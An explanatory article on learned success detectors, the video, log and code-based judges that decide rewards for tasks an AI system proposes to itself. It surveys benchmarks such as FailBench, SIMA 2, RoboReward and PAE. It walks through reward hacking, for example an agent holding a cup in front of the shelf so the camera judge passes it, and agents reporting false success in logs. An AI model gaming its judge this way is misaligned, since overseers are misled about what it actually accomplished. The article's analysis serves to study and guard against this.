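# Learned success detectors for tasks that AI systems set themselves

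## What is a success detector, and why do self-proposed tasks need one?

A success detector is the part of an AI training system that determines whether a finished attempt at a task succeeded. It may be a model that processes a video or written log of the attempt, or a short program that checks the result. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova et al., 2023) gives two reasons to want one. An agent needs a signal of success to learn from, and its developers need a measure to tell good agents from bad ones.

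In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Traditionally, an engineer picks the task and writes the rule for giving the reward. Some newer systems use a model, called the task proposer, to choose tasks, because people cannot write enough by hand to keep a capable agent learning. Nobody has defined what it means to finish these invented tasks, so the system needs a success detector to judge whether the agent has completed them.

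### One task through the loop

For example, a robot arm might be trained in a simulated kitchen. The proposer, a language model with a description of the scene, writes "put the red cup on the shelf". The agent, the model in training, receives that sentence along with the camera images and moves the arm until it stops or runs out of time. The camera images and actions from one attempt make up its trajectory. The detector takes the sentence and the trajectory and returns a pass or a fail. A training update then makes the actions in a passed attempt more likely, and the proposer writes another task, often with a list of earlier passes and failures in its prompt. The cycle can run thousands of times without human involvement.

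The update depends only on the detector's verdict, which can be wrong in two ways. If the arm lets go of the cup at the very edge of the shelf and the cup falls just after the last image, the detector may pass the attempt. This is a false positive, and it makes the agent more likely to release cups at the edge. A false negative occurs when the detector fails a successful attempt, for example because the arm blocks the camera's view of a cup standing safely on the shelf.

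The proposer's seven-word sentence doesn't specify whether the task is done if the cup is upside down, standing on a plate on the shelf, or still in the gripper. The detector therefore determines which of these count as success, whether or not anyone intended that.

### Why the designer cannot write the check

A designer who had chosen the cup task could answer those questions and turn the answers into code: the cup's centre lies within the shelf's edges, the cup is upright, the gripper is open, and all of this holds for two seconds. This is laborious but possible for a fixed list of tasks. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on a desktop computer, has 134 different evaluation scripts, and its makers spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), has only 108 tasks, but they are longer and have about 27 checkpoints each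 on average. The team searched for ways to earn credit without doing the work, and for correct solutions that the scoring would reject. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route but the scoring script checks only the waypoints, a driving route can pass. Even careful designers make errors like this, and they find them by reviewing each task.

Nobody can review tasks that do not exist yet. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define a goal as a representation of the goal paired with a function that measures progress towards it, in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that set their own goals. In ordinary training on many goals, engineers supply both. A system that proposes a task by writing a sentence supplies only the representation.

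People could judge the attempts afterwards, but self-proposed practice produces so many that this would take a lot of time. Annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) spent more than 5,000 hours labelling attempts on 305 tasks, which is over 16 hours a task. They labelled individual steps as well as outcomes, so a simple pass or fail would have taken much less time. But in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) collected 12,000 attempts at 800 invented tasks to train one small model. At five minutes each, pass-or-fail judgments of those attempts would take 1,000 hours.

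*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a system that invents simulated worlds and tasks for a robot. In it, Faldor, Cully and colleagues call what is missing a "universal reward function", which could evaluate whether an agent has completed any task that anyone could propose. *SIMA 2* (2025), which describes an agent for video games, uses the same phrase. Such a function would have to handle tasks its makers never imagined, in unfamiliar surroundings, and interpret vague instructions as a sensible person would. It would also have to stay accurate as the agent changes, because attempts late in training may look nothing like the early ones. Du and colleagues point out that people themselves disagree about what counts as success for some goals, such as telling an entertaining story. No existing detector fully meets these requirements, and researchers use estimates instead.

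### The hidden reward and the estimated one

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, set this out formally for agents that browse the web. Let C be the distribution of tasks that real users will bring to the agent, and R the true reward, which might be whether the agent satisfied the user. Both stay hidden during training. In their place the system uses Ĉ, the tasks that a proposer invents, and R̂, the verdicts of a detector. Write π for the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and τ for the trajectory it produces on a task c. There are then two quantities to keep apart:

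- True performance: J(π) = the average of R(c, τ) over tasks c from C.
- Training objective: Ĵ(π) = the average of R̂(c, τ) over tasks c from Ĉ.

Training raises Ĵ, in the hope that J will rise with it. The difference between them splits into two parts if one asks how the agent would score on the invented tasks under the true reward:

J − Ĵ = (average of R on C − average of R on Ĉ) + (average of R on Ĉ − average of R̂ on Ĉ)

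The left bracket is the loss from practising on the wrong tasks. Even a perfect detector doesn't reduce this loss, because an agent can become flawless at shelving cups when people want their laundry folded. The right bracket comes from the detector's errors. When verdicts are 0 or 1, it equals the share of attempts that are false negatives minus the share that are false positives, so the two kinds of error can cancel. A detector that wrongly passes ten attempts and wrongly fails ten others reports the correct success rate, but the agent still learns from twenty wrong verdicts.

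Applying R to an invented task is complicated because no user asked for the cup, so no user's satisfaction can settle whether the attempt was good. In practice, researchers use a ground-truth check, which is a human verdict or a hand-written program that serves as the reference. Zhou, Yang and colleagues used such checks only after training, to test the finished agent on tasks that people had written.

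### Three kinds of detector

Success detectors differ most in the evidence they receive. One kind is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Du and colleagues trained theirs to answer a yes-or-no question about a short clip, such as "Did the robot successfully…?" followed by the task. This detector can work on a real robot because it needs only a camera and a sentence describing the task, not access to the inner workings of the environment. However, it can't take into account anything the camera misses. In *ProactiveVLA* (2026), a robot explores by setting itself tasks, and a separate visual verifier compares images from before and after the action. Under its prompt, neither touching a stove knob nor a tool's own message of success is enough evidence that the stove is on. The verifier can also answer "uncertain" instead of having to choose between pass and fail.

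A language model can instead read a log. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Voyager*, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft. They gave GPT-4 the task and a text description of the game state, including the player's inventory and position, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. If the task is to obtain a stone shovel, the inventory shows whether the agent has one. In the kitchen, a log may contain much less of the information needed to judge success. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that act in the physical world, notes that a clean execution log looks the same whether a coffee pot sits flat on the burner or tilted. A log can also contain the agent's own mistaken beliefs. The survey cites a study of a machine that dismantles car batteries, in which 11 of the 13 failures in one setting of the harder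 task were false reports of success, where the agent's inventory listed screws as removed that were still in place.

The remaining kind of detector is a generated test, which is code that a model writes to check the task. In the system of Zhou, Levine and colleagues, the model that proposes a task also writes a function that inspects the agent's answer and the final state of the environment, such as a shop's order database. Such a test can read exact values that no camera shows, and it takes almost no compute to rerun. But it checks only what its code covers. For example, a test that compares the cup's height with the shelf's will pass a cup that the gripper is holding beside the shelf. Li and colleagues warn that when one model writes both the task and the test, both can contain the same misreading. Generated tests also need a state that code can read, which is available in simulators and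 on computers but not in most kitchens.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews roughly 150 ways of verifying robot behaviour and compares them on availability and credibility. Availability is how early and often a method can give verdicts, and how few resources each one takes. Credibility is how informative a high score is about the task. Across the families of methods reviewed, credibility fell as availability rose. Systems that practise on tasks they set themselves need many verdicts, which pushes designers towards more available but less credible methods.

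### Four jobs for one verdict

The most direct way to use a detector's verdict is as the reward. A false positive then rewards the agent for failing, and because training reinforces rewarded behavior, the agent can learn to trigger a mistake that the detector at first made only rarely. False negatives also matter, because if the detector rejects nearly every attempt at a hard task, the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

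A verdict can also filter training data: the system keeps the attempts that pass and trains the agent to imitate them. With rewards of 0 and 1, using verdicts as rewards can be equivalent to filtering. Zhou, Levine and colleagues use the simplest form of reinforcement learning, which multiplies each attempt's contribution to the update by its reward. Rejected attempts contribute nothing, so the agent in effect imitates the accepted ones. A false positive therefore trains the agent to imitate a failure. A false negative removes one good example, which usually does little harm. But if the detector always rejects the same kind of success, a good way of doing the task disappears from the data.

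Other systems store whatever passes and build on it. Voyager stores the program behind a passed attempt in a skill library, where later programs can call it. OMNI-EPIC adds passed tasks to an archive and begins training on a new task from the policy that passed the most similar old one. False positives do lasting damage in these systems because later work builds on a skill the agent never had. After a false negative, OMNI-EPIC revises the task, perhaps making it simpler, and after repeated failures it records the task as one the agent could not learn.

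The detector's last job is to guide the proposer by showing whether its tasks are too easy or too hard. In *Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, 2026), an agent practises on invented office and customer-service tasks and collects written advice from its failures, with no change to the model itself. A language-model judge compares each trajectory with success conditions written along with the task. If the agent passes its first three attempts, the task counts as too easy. After eight failures it counts as too hard, and the proposer revises it. False positives push the difficulty up before the agent is ready, and false negatives push it down when the agent has already learned the task.

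One detector often does several of these jobs, which call for different balances between false acceptances and false rejections. Edy and colleagues consider a judge that errs towards rejection safer for deciding which advice to keep. That bias also makes tasks look harder than they are.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts at the cup task, and a person checks every one against the detector's verdict.

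| | Cup on the shelf | Cup not on the shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector passes | 27 | 14 (false positives) | 41 |
| Detector fails | 3 (false negatives) | 56 | 59 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real successes that the detector passes, here 27 of 30, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of failures that it passes, 14 of 70, or 20%. Precision is the share of passes that are real successes, 27 of 41, or about 66%. So about a third of the attempts the agent learns from are failures, even though the detector judges 83 of the 100 attempts correctly.

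The overall accuracy of 83% makes the detector look better than it is, since marking every attempt a failure would score 70%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on successes (90%) and on failures (80%), which gives 0.85, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The best of the 13 video judges tested on robot attempts in *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) reached 0.77. Another common measure, Cohen's kappa, is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, and it is about 0.63 for the cup table. Edy and colleagues' judge reached a kappa of 0.81 against the official checks of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, with a precision of 94% and a recall of 85%. But those tasks came from the benchmark, and their success conditions were restated from its official requirements. Conditions that a proposer invents may be less sound.

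Precision depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the detector. If the proposer moves to a harder task on which only 10 of 100 attempts succeed, a detector with the same error rates as before passes 9 real successes and 18 failures, and precision drops to 33%. On an infeasible task, one that cannot be done in its environment, every pass is false. This matters for self-proposed tasks because a good proposer keeps choosing tasks the agent often fails, and it will sometimes choose an infeasible one by accident.

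Further training can then make the detector wrong more often. Suppose the agent learns to hold a cup just in front of the shelf, where it looks from the camera's angle like a cup standing on the shelf. After more training, the person counts again and finds 30 cups on the shelf, as before. The detector still passes 27 of them, but it now also passes 49 of the 70 failures, so the pass rate has risen from 41% to 76%. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to stand for, and it requires no intent on the agent's part.

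## Can a model tell from video that a task was done?

A vision-language model can usually detect when a familiar task is done in a familiar setting. It makes many more errors on new tasks, in new laboratories, and where success depends on whether two objects are touching. These limits are serious when a system sets its own practice tasks, because it keeps producing tasks that nobody prepared the detector for.

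### A yes-or-no question about a clip

Du and colleagues named their 2023 method SuccessVQA after visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. They cut recorded attempts into eight-frame clips, at one frame per second, and paired each clip with a yes-or-no question about the task. Human raters had marked when each task was done, so the right answer was "yes" if the clip ended with the task complete and "no" otherwise. The team then fine-tuned (further trained) Flamingo, a general vision-language model, on these questions in three separate domains.

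One setting was a simulated house full of toys and furniture, where people had made up the tasks. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.83 for new attempts and 0.85 for attempts by new agents. Human raters, who sometimes disagree with each other, score about 0.88. On unfamiliar tasks, the model fell to 0.59, and a detector built specially for the house fell to 0.50, the level expected from random guessing. The unfamiliar tasks were similar to those in the training data. For example, the training data included objects arranged in an arc or a triangle, and a test task was to arrange them in a square.

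The 0.59 is the most relevant of these figures for a system that invents its own tasks. The 0.85 is encouraging, but those new agents had not practised against this detector.

In the robot domain, an arm inserted gears into a basket or removed them. Under the original conditions, the specialised detectors scored 0.97 to 0.99 and SuccessVQA scored 0.82 to 0.96. When Du and colleagues moved the camera to the other side of the basket, three of the six specialised detectors fell almost to chance, while SuccessVQA's score dropped by less than 0.08 on every task. Adding irrelevant objects to the basket lowered its score by at most 0.05. Du and colleagues also used both kinds of detector to choose which demonstrations a robot should imitate. When inserting the large gear, the robot succeeded in 30% of 100 tests with SuccessVQA and in 33% with the specialised detector.

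The third domain was Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday jobs such as washing dishes. The model scored 0.99 on the videos it trained on and 0.62 on new ones. So SuccessVQA worked with a new view of a known task, but not with new tasks or the variety of ordinary homes.

### Thirteen detectors on fourteen sources

Flamingo performed close to chance without fine-tuning. Newer general models can judge a recording with only a prompt, and several groups have also trained specialised detectors for robot failures. Most of these groups tested their detector on recordings from a single project, with the same robots, cameras and way of producing failures throughout. FailBench, which Navasardyan and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether detectors score as well on recordings from other projects.

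The dataset contains 2,197 attempts, of which 1,176 are failures and 1,021 are successes. They come from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. In the rest, someone staged the mistake or altered the recording. The success labels come from the original sources, but the team inspected about a quarter of the samples and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

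The 13 detectors were six general vision-language models, two models trained for general robot work, and five trained specifically to judge robot attempts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first with an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, followed by the openly available Gemma-4-31B at 0.75. OpenAI's older GPT-4o reached 0.69. Accuracy varied widely between sources. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one set of staged failures but 0.60 on a large collection of attempts in which people steered the robot, so testing it on only one of these would be a very poor guide to its accuracy on the other.

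All five specialised detectors scored below the general models they had been trained from. The largest gap was for ViFailback-8B, at 0.59 against 0.68. The smallest was for Guardian, which almost tied with its base model at 0.63, but two of the sources came from Guardian's own developers. Without those two, Guardian scored 0.60 and its base model 0.64. The extra training probably taught these models to recognise the failures in their own project's recordings. Fine-tuning could only help Du and colleagues because their base model performed at chance, whereas the 2026 base models already had a general ability that fine-tuning could weaken.

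In at least one case, the problem was not apparent from the published score. RoboFAC-7B had a reported accuracy of 81% on a test set in which 80% of the attempts were failures, so labeling every attempt a failure would have scored 80%. FailBench includes 60 attempts from the same project, half of them successes, and RoboFAC-7B labeled 58 of the 60 as failures.

### Motion shows in the image, and contact often does not

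The detectors did worst on REASSEMBLE, a set of assembly steps such as aligning, twisting and pushing parts on a standard task board. They averaged 0.52, and none scored above 0.60. In later runs on the same attempts, Gemma reached 0.61 with the full image and 0.65 with the irrelevant part of it blacked out. These scores are still too low for a detector that supplies rewards.

Navasardyan and colleagues think the difference comes from what the camera can show. If a robot puts a cup on the table instead of the shelf, a large patch of the image is in the wrong place. But when a peg stops just short of the bottom of its hole, or a gripper closes beside a part instead of around it, the final image may be nearly identical to one of a success. In a shot wide enough to show the whole workspace, the evidence of failure may cover only a few dozen pixels.

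This explanation fits the scores, but the evidence for it is informal. The team checked a small share of the errors by hand, mostly Gemma's, and did not count how many involved contact. They also suggest that assembly could be hard because the parts are small or because a judge needs to know the particular board. Either could produce low scores even if contact is not especially hard to judge. Four of the sources recorded force or sound, which might reveal contact directly, but the detectors received only images and the instruction.

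Detectors can also be wrong when the motion is visible. Navasardyan and colleagues found that, in the errors they inspected, detectors mostly caught a robot acting on the wrong object. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a clear exception in Robometer, a reward model trained on robot recordings. In a simulation where a robot was instructed to open the middle drawer, they measured how often Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.50 is chance. The figure was 0.85 over all failures, but only 0.54 when the robot had opened the upper drawer instead. To score those failures correctly, the detector has to connect the open drawer to the word "middle" as well as see that a drawer is open, which is the easy part.

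### Doubtful attempts tend to pass

Gemma writes out its reasoning before it answers, which let Navasardyan and colleagues see how some of the errors arose. The reasoning often identified exactly what was uncertain, but the model passed the attempt anyway. After a failed attempt to stack objects, its reasoning ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." It treated success as the default unless there was proof of failure. It also passed an attempt in which the robot carried a bolt to its hole but turned it only halfway. In another recording, the grapes appeared from one angle to be between the gripper's jaws. Two other views showed them still on the table, but Gemma again answered "success".

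This bias produces false positives, which are especially harmful when verdicts serve as rewards. It is unclear how common the bias is, because the team read the reasoning of only one model. Gemini 3 Flash shows some sign of it, since it caught only 40% of failures in a set of 30 failed kitchen tasks, and 57% in a rerun. But RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B have a strong bias in the opposite direction and judge most of the successful attempts to be failures.

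Gemma's wrong answers came with more reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464, so it's unlikely that the errors came simply from too little reasoning on hard cases. Reasoning for longer about the same recording might still help, because a difficult recording could cause both the long reasoning and the error. But the examples suggest why it may not help much. A model that assumes success unless it finds proof of failure can reason at length about an unclear image and still pass the attempt. Reasoning also can't recover details that the image lacks, and it can introduce false ones. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl was empty in every later frame, but when Gemma checked its own answer, it described the apple as clearly visible inside.

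Combining detectors made little difference. A majority vote of the three strongest scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best of them alone. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55.

Cropping the image helped slightly more. Navasardyan and colleagues gave a model four frames and the task sentence, and asked it to draw a rectangle around the region that would decide the outcome, without telling it whether the attempt had succeeded. The detector then judged the cropped recording, but images from moving cameras were not cropped. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.80. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose by 0.11 on one simulated source, probably because the important object was small in a wide scene, but it fell on three sources and rose only from 0.57 to 0.59 on assembly.

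Cropping seems to help by removing distractions. With Gemma as the detector, blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, while enlarging the crop to the original image size worked less well than leaving it small. Cropping can focus a detector on the peg, but the detector still can't reliably tell whether the peg is seated if it looks the same either way.

### SIMA 2 and its Gemini judge

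*SIMA 2* describes a complete practice loop for a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D games as a person would, using the images on the screen and a keyboard and mouse. A task setter proposes something the agent can probably do from its current position in the game. A separate reward model serves as the detector and scores the agent's attempts from video, and the team trains the agent on the scored attempts. The task setter can also receive the scores and use them to choose tasks that exercise weak skills. The agent, task setter and reward model are all based on Google's Gemini models.

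The reward model scores each video from 0 to 100 under a rubric, based on whether the agent completed the task and how well it avoided unnecessary actions. The team calibrated the rubric with a small set of recordings for which people had compared two attempts and chosen the better one. They adjusted the rubric's prompt so that its scores agreed with those choices.

A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team gives no reason for choosing 50, and the calibration can't justify it, because comparisons between attempts rank them without showing where success begins. If people prefer attempt A to attempt B, scores of 80 and 60 fit that preference as well as scores of 40 and 20 do, but both attempts pass in the first case and both fail in the second. Setting a threshold requires people to judge individual attempts as successes or failures. The team had collected such judgments on game recordings,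 but it doesn't report how often the reward model agrees with them at the 50-point threshold. Because the score also includes directness, an agent that wanders around before lighting a campfire could score below 50, and one that goes straight to the campfire but doesn't quite light it could score above 50.

The team first tested the loop on a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game the agent had not previously trained on. The tasks included gathering berries, opening a workshop menu and putting out a campfire. At first the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players.

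The reward model produced all of these scores, including those of the human players. In the notation of the previous section, the results show that Ĵ went up, but the quantity of interest is J. The same curve would appear if the agent had learned to make videos that the reward model overrates. Some of the improvement is surely real, though how much is unknown. The team shows the agent reaching objects and putting out a campfire, which it could not do before, and an open menu should be easy to recognise from video. The comparison with people is weaker still, because the agent had trained on a rubric that rewards direct play, and nothing suggests that the human players were trying to satisfy it.

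The team could have measured performance on at least some ASKA tasks more independently. Before the agent practiced in ASKA, they had tested it there using programs that check for on-screen text and other visible signs. Running those programs again after practice would have shown whether the two measures rose together.

The second ASKA result is better evidence. This time the agent practised on tasks from the task setter, and a person then guided it through the game's technology tree, the sequence of things a player must make to progress. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further than it had before practice. The team does not say who recorded the milestones. But a player can build a shelter in this game only after completing a chain of earlier steps, so behaviour that merely looked right on video would not produce one. The main weakness is that a person chose the instructions,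 so some of the progress may be due to good guidance.

In the last test, the agent practised in realistic scenes produced by Genie 3, a model that generates explorable worlds from a description or an image. The agent trained on city scenes, where its scores on many tasks rose by 25 points or more. The team then tested it in natural landscapes, where its scores also rose on most of the tasks. The gains in new worlds make it unlikely that the agent had merely memorised the city scenes, but the same reward model scored both sets. If that model scores walking towards a target too highly, for example, an agent can exploit the error in a forest as easily as in a street. A generated world may also have no underlying record of objects that a program could check, which would leave human raters as the obvious independent test. The team used five raters per video for some of its other games, but reports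 no human ratings for the practice results in ASKA or Genie 3.

### Do the newer judges change the picture?

Work on robot reward models grew quickly in 2026. Many of the new models estimate how far a task has progressed, so an agent gets some credit for partial success. Successful demonstrations are much easier to find than failures, so developers often create failures artificially. *Dream2Reward* (2026) lists several methods, including playing recordings backwards and pairing a video with the wrong instruction. *TOPReward* (2026) avoids special training by using the probability that an existing video model assigns to the task being complete.

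Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, present the strongest evidence that specialised training can work. They trained models on about 45,000 scored examples, many of them successful recordings that they had cut short or given a different instruction. The larger model scores an attempt from 1 to 5, and on the team's own benchmark it came first of 22, with an average error of 0.67 points against 0.89 for its base model. The team then used it to train a real robot on two tasks, and compared it with human rewards and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robot work. These are the success rates over 20 trials per task:

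| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

A robot can learn a great deal from the rewards of an imperfect video judge like RoboReward, although it learned more from human rewards. But the same RoboReward model scored 0.62 on FailBench, below its base model's 0.68. Even on the FailBench samples taken from RoboReward's own benchmark, both models scored 0.71. These results are compatible because a model can get closer to the right score on a five-point scale without getting better at separating complete success from everything else.

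FailBench also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) tested several of them alongside his own specialised judge, also called RoboJev. One test used recordings of the SO-101, a type of robot arm that appears in RoboJev's training data. The other used 459 attempts from laboratories and robot set-ups outside that training data. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Judge | SO-101 arm | Other set-ups |
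|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| RoboJev's base model | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Specialised training helped RoboJev on the robot it had trained on but gave it no advantage elsewhere, which matches the pattern from FailBench. The general models also did much worse on the other set-ups, even though none of them had RoboJev's robot training, so those recordings are probably harder in themselves.

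FailBench also includes attempts from both of Chen's collections, so older and newer models can be roughly compared. On the SO-101 collection, the best detector in FailBench scored 0.78, compared with 0.93 for the GPT-6 models. On the other collection, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 in FailBench, better than any of the newer models did in Chen's test. But the two projects chose different attempts, and FailBench's were probably easier because it left out partial successes, duplicate wrist-camera recordings and one moving camera. The newer models also saw only four still images per attempt. More images might help, but RoboJev's base model improved only from 0.77 to 0.79 when Chen gave it ten images and a different prompt. The newest models seem to be much better in some settings, but there is no sign yet that they are reliable across unfamiliar ones.

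Part of the remaining error comes from the pass mark, the probability above which a judge counts an attempt as a success. RoboJev gives each attempt a probability of success, and on the unfamiliar set-ups a random success received a higher probability than a random failure 89% of the time. But the probabilities were often too low, so RoboJev marked many successful attempts as failures, the opposite of Gemma's bias. A designer could correct this by lowering the pass mark, using some attempts from the new set-up that people had already judged. A system that keeps inventing tasks would need more human verdicts whenever the new tasks shifted the probabilities.

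Some videos don't show whether the task succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 robot videos from public collections, and the person could not tell for 65 of them. The judges in his comparison got 93% or 94% of the other 135 right, but a practice loop would also have to handle the unclear third. It could discard those videos or film the task from another angle. If it forces a verdict instead, the result will depend on the judge's bias.

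A model that sets its own tasks also chooses their wording, which adds a difficulty that these tests do not measure. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, showed judges the same robot video with several versions of the instruction, such as "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". They removed any version that one of three language models flagged as changing the meaning. When the versions differed only in synonyms, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave 15% of the videos both a passing and a failing score. The share rose to 30% when the new wording described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse. Each video had at least five versions, and one verdict that differed from the rest was enough for the video to count. Individual rewordings reversed GPT-5.1's original verdict less often, in 4%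 of cases for synonyms and 10% for switches between action and result.

Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce these contradictions, but training on robot recordings seemed to. The smaller RoboReward model gave contradictory judgments on 3% of the videos with synonyms and 9% with the larger changes. It had an advantage, though, because Jeung and colleagues built their test from RoboReward's own benchmark.

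## Is checking a computer task easier than doing it?

Most systems that practise on self-proposed tasks rely on a model's ability to recognise when a task is finished, even if it could not carry out the task itself. This works for many short computer tasks whose result is visible on the screen. It is much less reliable when the result is stored in a database that the judging model cannot read, or when checking an answer means repeating the search that produced it.

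Zhou, Yang and colleagues give online shopping as an example. A vision-language model can usually tell from the last screenshot whether the right product is in the cart. It is worse at navigating the website to put the product there.

### The argument from search

An agent has to find a sequence of actions that works among a great many that don't. If each page offers 20 things to click and a task takes ten clicks, there are about ten trillion possible sequences. A judge only has to look at where one sequence ended. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training models where no exact check exists, argues more generally that anyone with a checker can solve a task by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the extra work in doing a task is the search.

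The argument assumes an accurate checker that has all the evidence it needs. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that the argument also works best when there are few right answers. If a question has only one right answer, anyone who can produce it can also check other answers by comparison, so producing can't be easier than checking. Producing can be easier when there are many right answers. For example, it is trivial to draw two networks with different structures, but deciding whether two large networks have the same structure can be hard. Similarly, an agent asked to write a helpful product review can produce an obviously acceptable one, while a judge also has to rule on borderline reviews.

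Checking some tasks also requires a search. If the task is to find the cheapest flight, a screenshot of one flight and its price doesn't show whether a cheaper one exists. To find out, a judge would have to look through the other flights, which is most of the original task.

Direct tests on language models mostly support the idea that checking is easier than doing. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. Each model's share of correct verdicts was higher than its share of correct steps. The two shares would be equal if a model approved every step, so these models did more than that. However, a model whose steps were mostly wrong could also score well by rejecting nearly all of them. For facts, the advantage seems to depend on training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that checking was easier only within a certain range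 of exposure to the facts during training, and cites other work in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

### From a website's name to a trained agent

Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), which Zhou, Yang and colleagues published in December 2024, is a training system built on the premise that checking a task is easier than doing it. The proposer, Claude 3 Sonnet, receives the name of a well-known website and an example task, and writes new tasks 25 at a time. It is instructed to write tasks that a typical user might want done, that take three to seven steps, and that need no sign-in. It must also be possible to judge whether the agent succeeded from its last three screenshots and its answer alone. For the main experiments on real websites, the team generated 100,000 tasks before training began.

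The agent is LLaVA-1.6, an open vision-language model. At each step it receives a screenshot in which every link, button and text box has a number. It writes out its reasoning, then picks a number and an action, such as clicking or typing. An attempt ends when the agent submits an answer or after ten steps.

Claude 3 Sonnet is also the evaluator. It receives the task, the submitted answer and the last three screenshots, but not the agent's reasoning, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Its prompt includes a warning that agents often make up answers and an instruction to fail any answer that the screenshots don't support. After each batch of up to 4,096 attempts, the agent is trained to imitate all the reasoning and actions in the attempts that passed. The proposer and evaluator stay the same throughout.

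This loop needs some successes to start from, and the untrained LLaVA models completed almost no tasks. The team therefore first trained them to imitate 11,220 attempts that Claude 3 Sonnet had made on 85 other websites. This raised the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to a 14.9% success rate on WebVoyager, a benchmark that here covered 557 tasks on 13 websites such as Amazon and GitHub. Practice with PAE then raised the rate to 22.3%.

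### A judge that could barely use the web

Claude 3 Sonnet completes 42.4% of WebVoyager tasks itself, so the agent's gain from 14.9% to 22.3% might only reflect knowledge transferred from a stronger model. To test this, Zhou, Yang and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2VL-7B, a small open model that completed only 1.4% of the tasks. With Qwen2VL-7B as proposer and evaluator, the agent's success rate rose from 14.9% to 21.7%, close to the 22.3% reached with Claude 3 Sonnet. On websites where the agent had never practised, its success rate rose from 9.1% to 13.7%.

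Claude 3 Sonnet graded all of these attempts, so its errors affect the scores. The team's other test, WebArena Easy, avoids this problem because programs check the results. It has 208 tasks on private copies of a map, a forum and a shop.

| Proposer and evaluator | Its own success rate on the tasks | Agent's success rate after practice |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | – | 18.0% |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 7.5% | 23.1% |
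| Qwen2VL-72B | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.0% | 24.6% |

The agent learned from a judge that was much worse than the agent at the tasks. When Qwen2VL-72B was the judge, the agent ended up slightly better than Qwen2VL-72B. How well a judge could do the tasks had little effect on how much the agent improved.

These results probably exaggerate the gap between checking and doing. Qwen2VL-7B mostly failed at the mechanics of browsing, such as choosing the right numbered button. LLaVA had the same problem until demonstrations raised its score from 0% to 14.9%. Qwen2VL-7B's score of 1.4% therefore partly reflects a lack of practice with the browser, and the model may still understand web pages fairly well. That understanding would be enough for PAE, which only needs a judge that can read the page.

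The team lists as a limitation that open models are too unreliable to serve as evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with the table. But an unreliable judge can still be useful. Suppose an agent succeeds in 15 of 100 attempts, and the judge passes 12 of those successes along with 17 of the 85 failures. If the agent then learns by imitating the attempts that passed, 41% of its examples are successes, compared with 15% without filtering.

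### Why judging the outcome worked best

Zhou, Yang and colleagues also compared three ways of using Claude 3 Sonnet as the evaluator. The first was PAE's method, which judges the final outcome. The second judged whether each step brought the agent closer to the goal, and the agent then imitated all the approved steps. In the third, Claude 3 Sonnet was given three examples of WebArena's hand-written checks and wrote a program to check each new task.

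The agent trained with an outcome judge did best on WebArena Easy. The step-by-step judge was too lenient and sometimes described things that had not happened, and the agent trained with it performed worse than before practice. The generated checking programs often required something impossible, such as reaching a web address that did not exist. No attempt could pass those checks, so the agent couldn't learn from most of the tasks.

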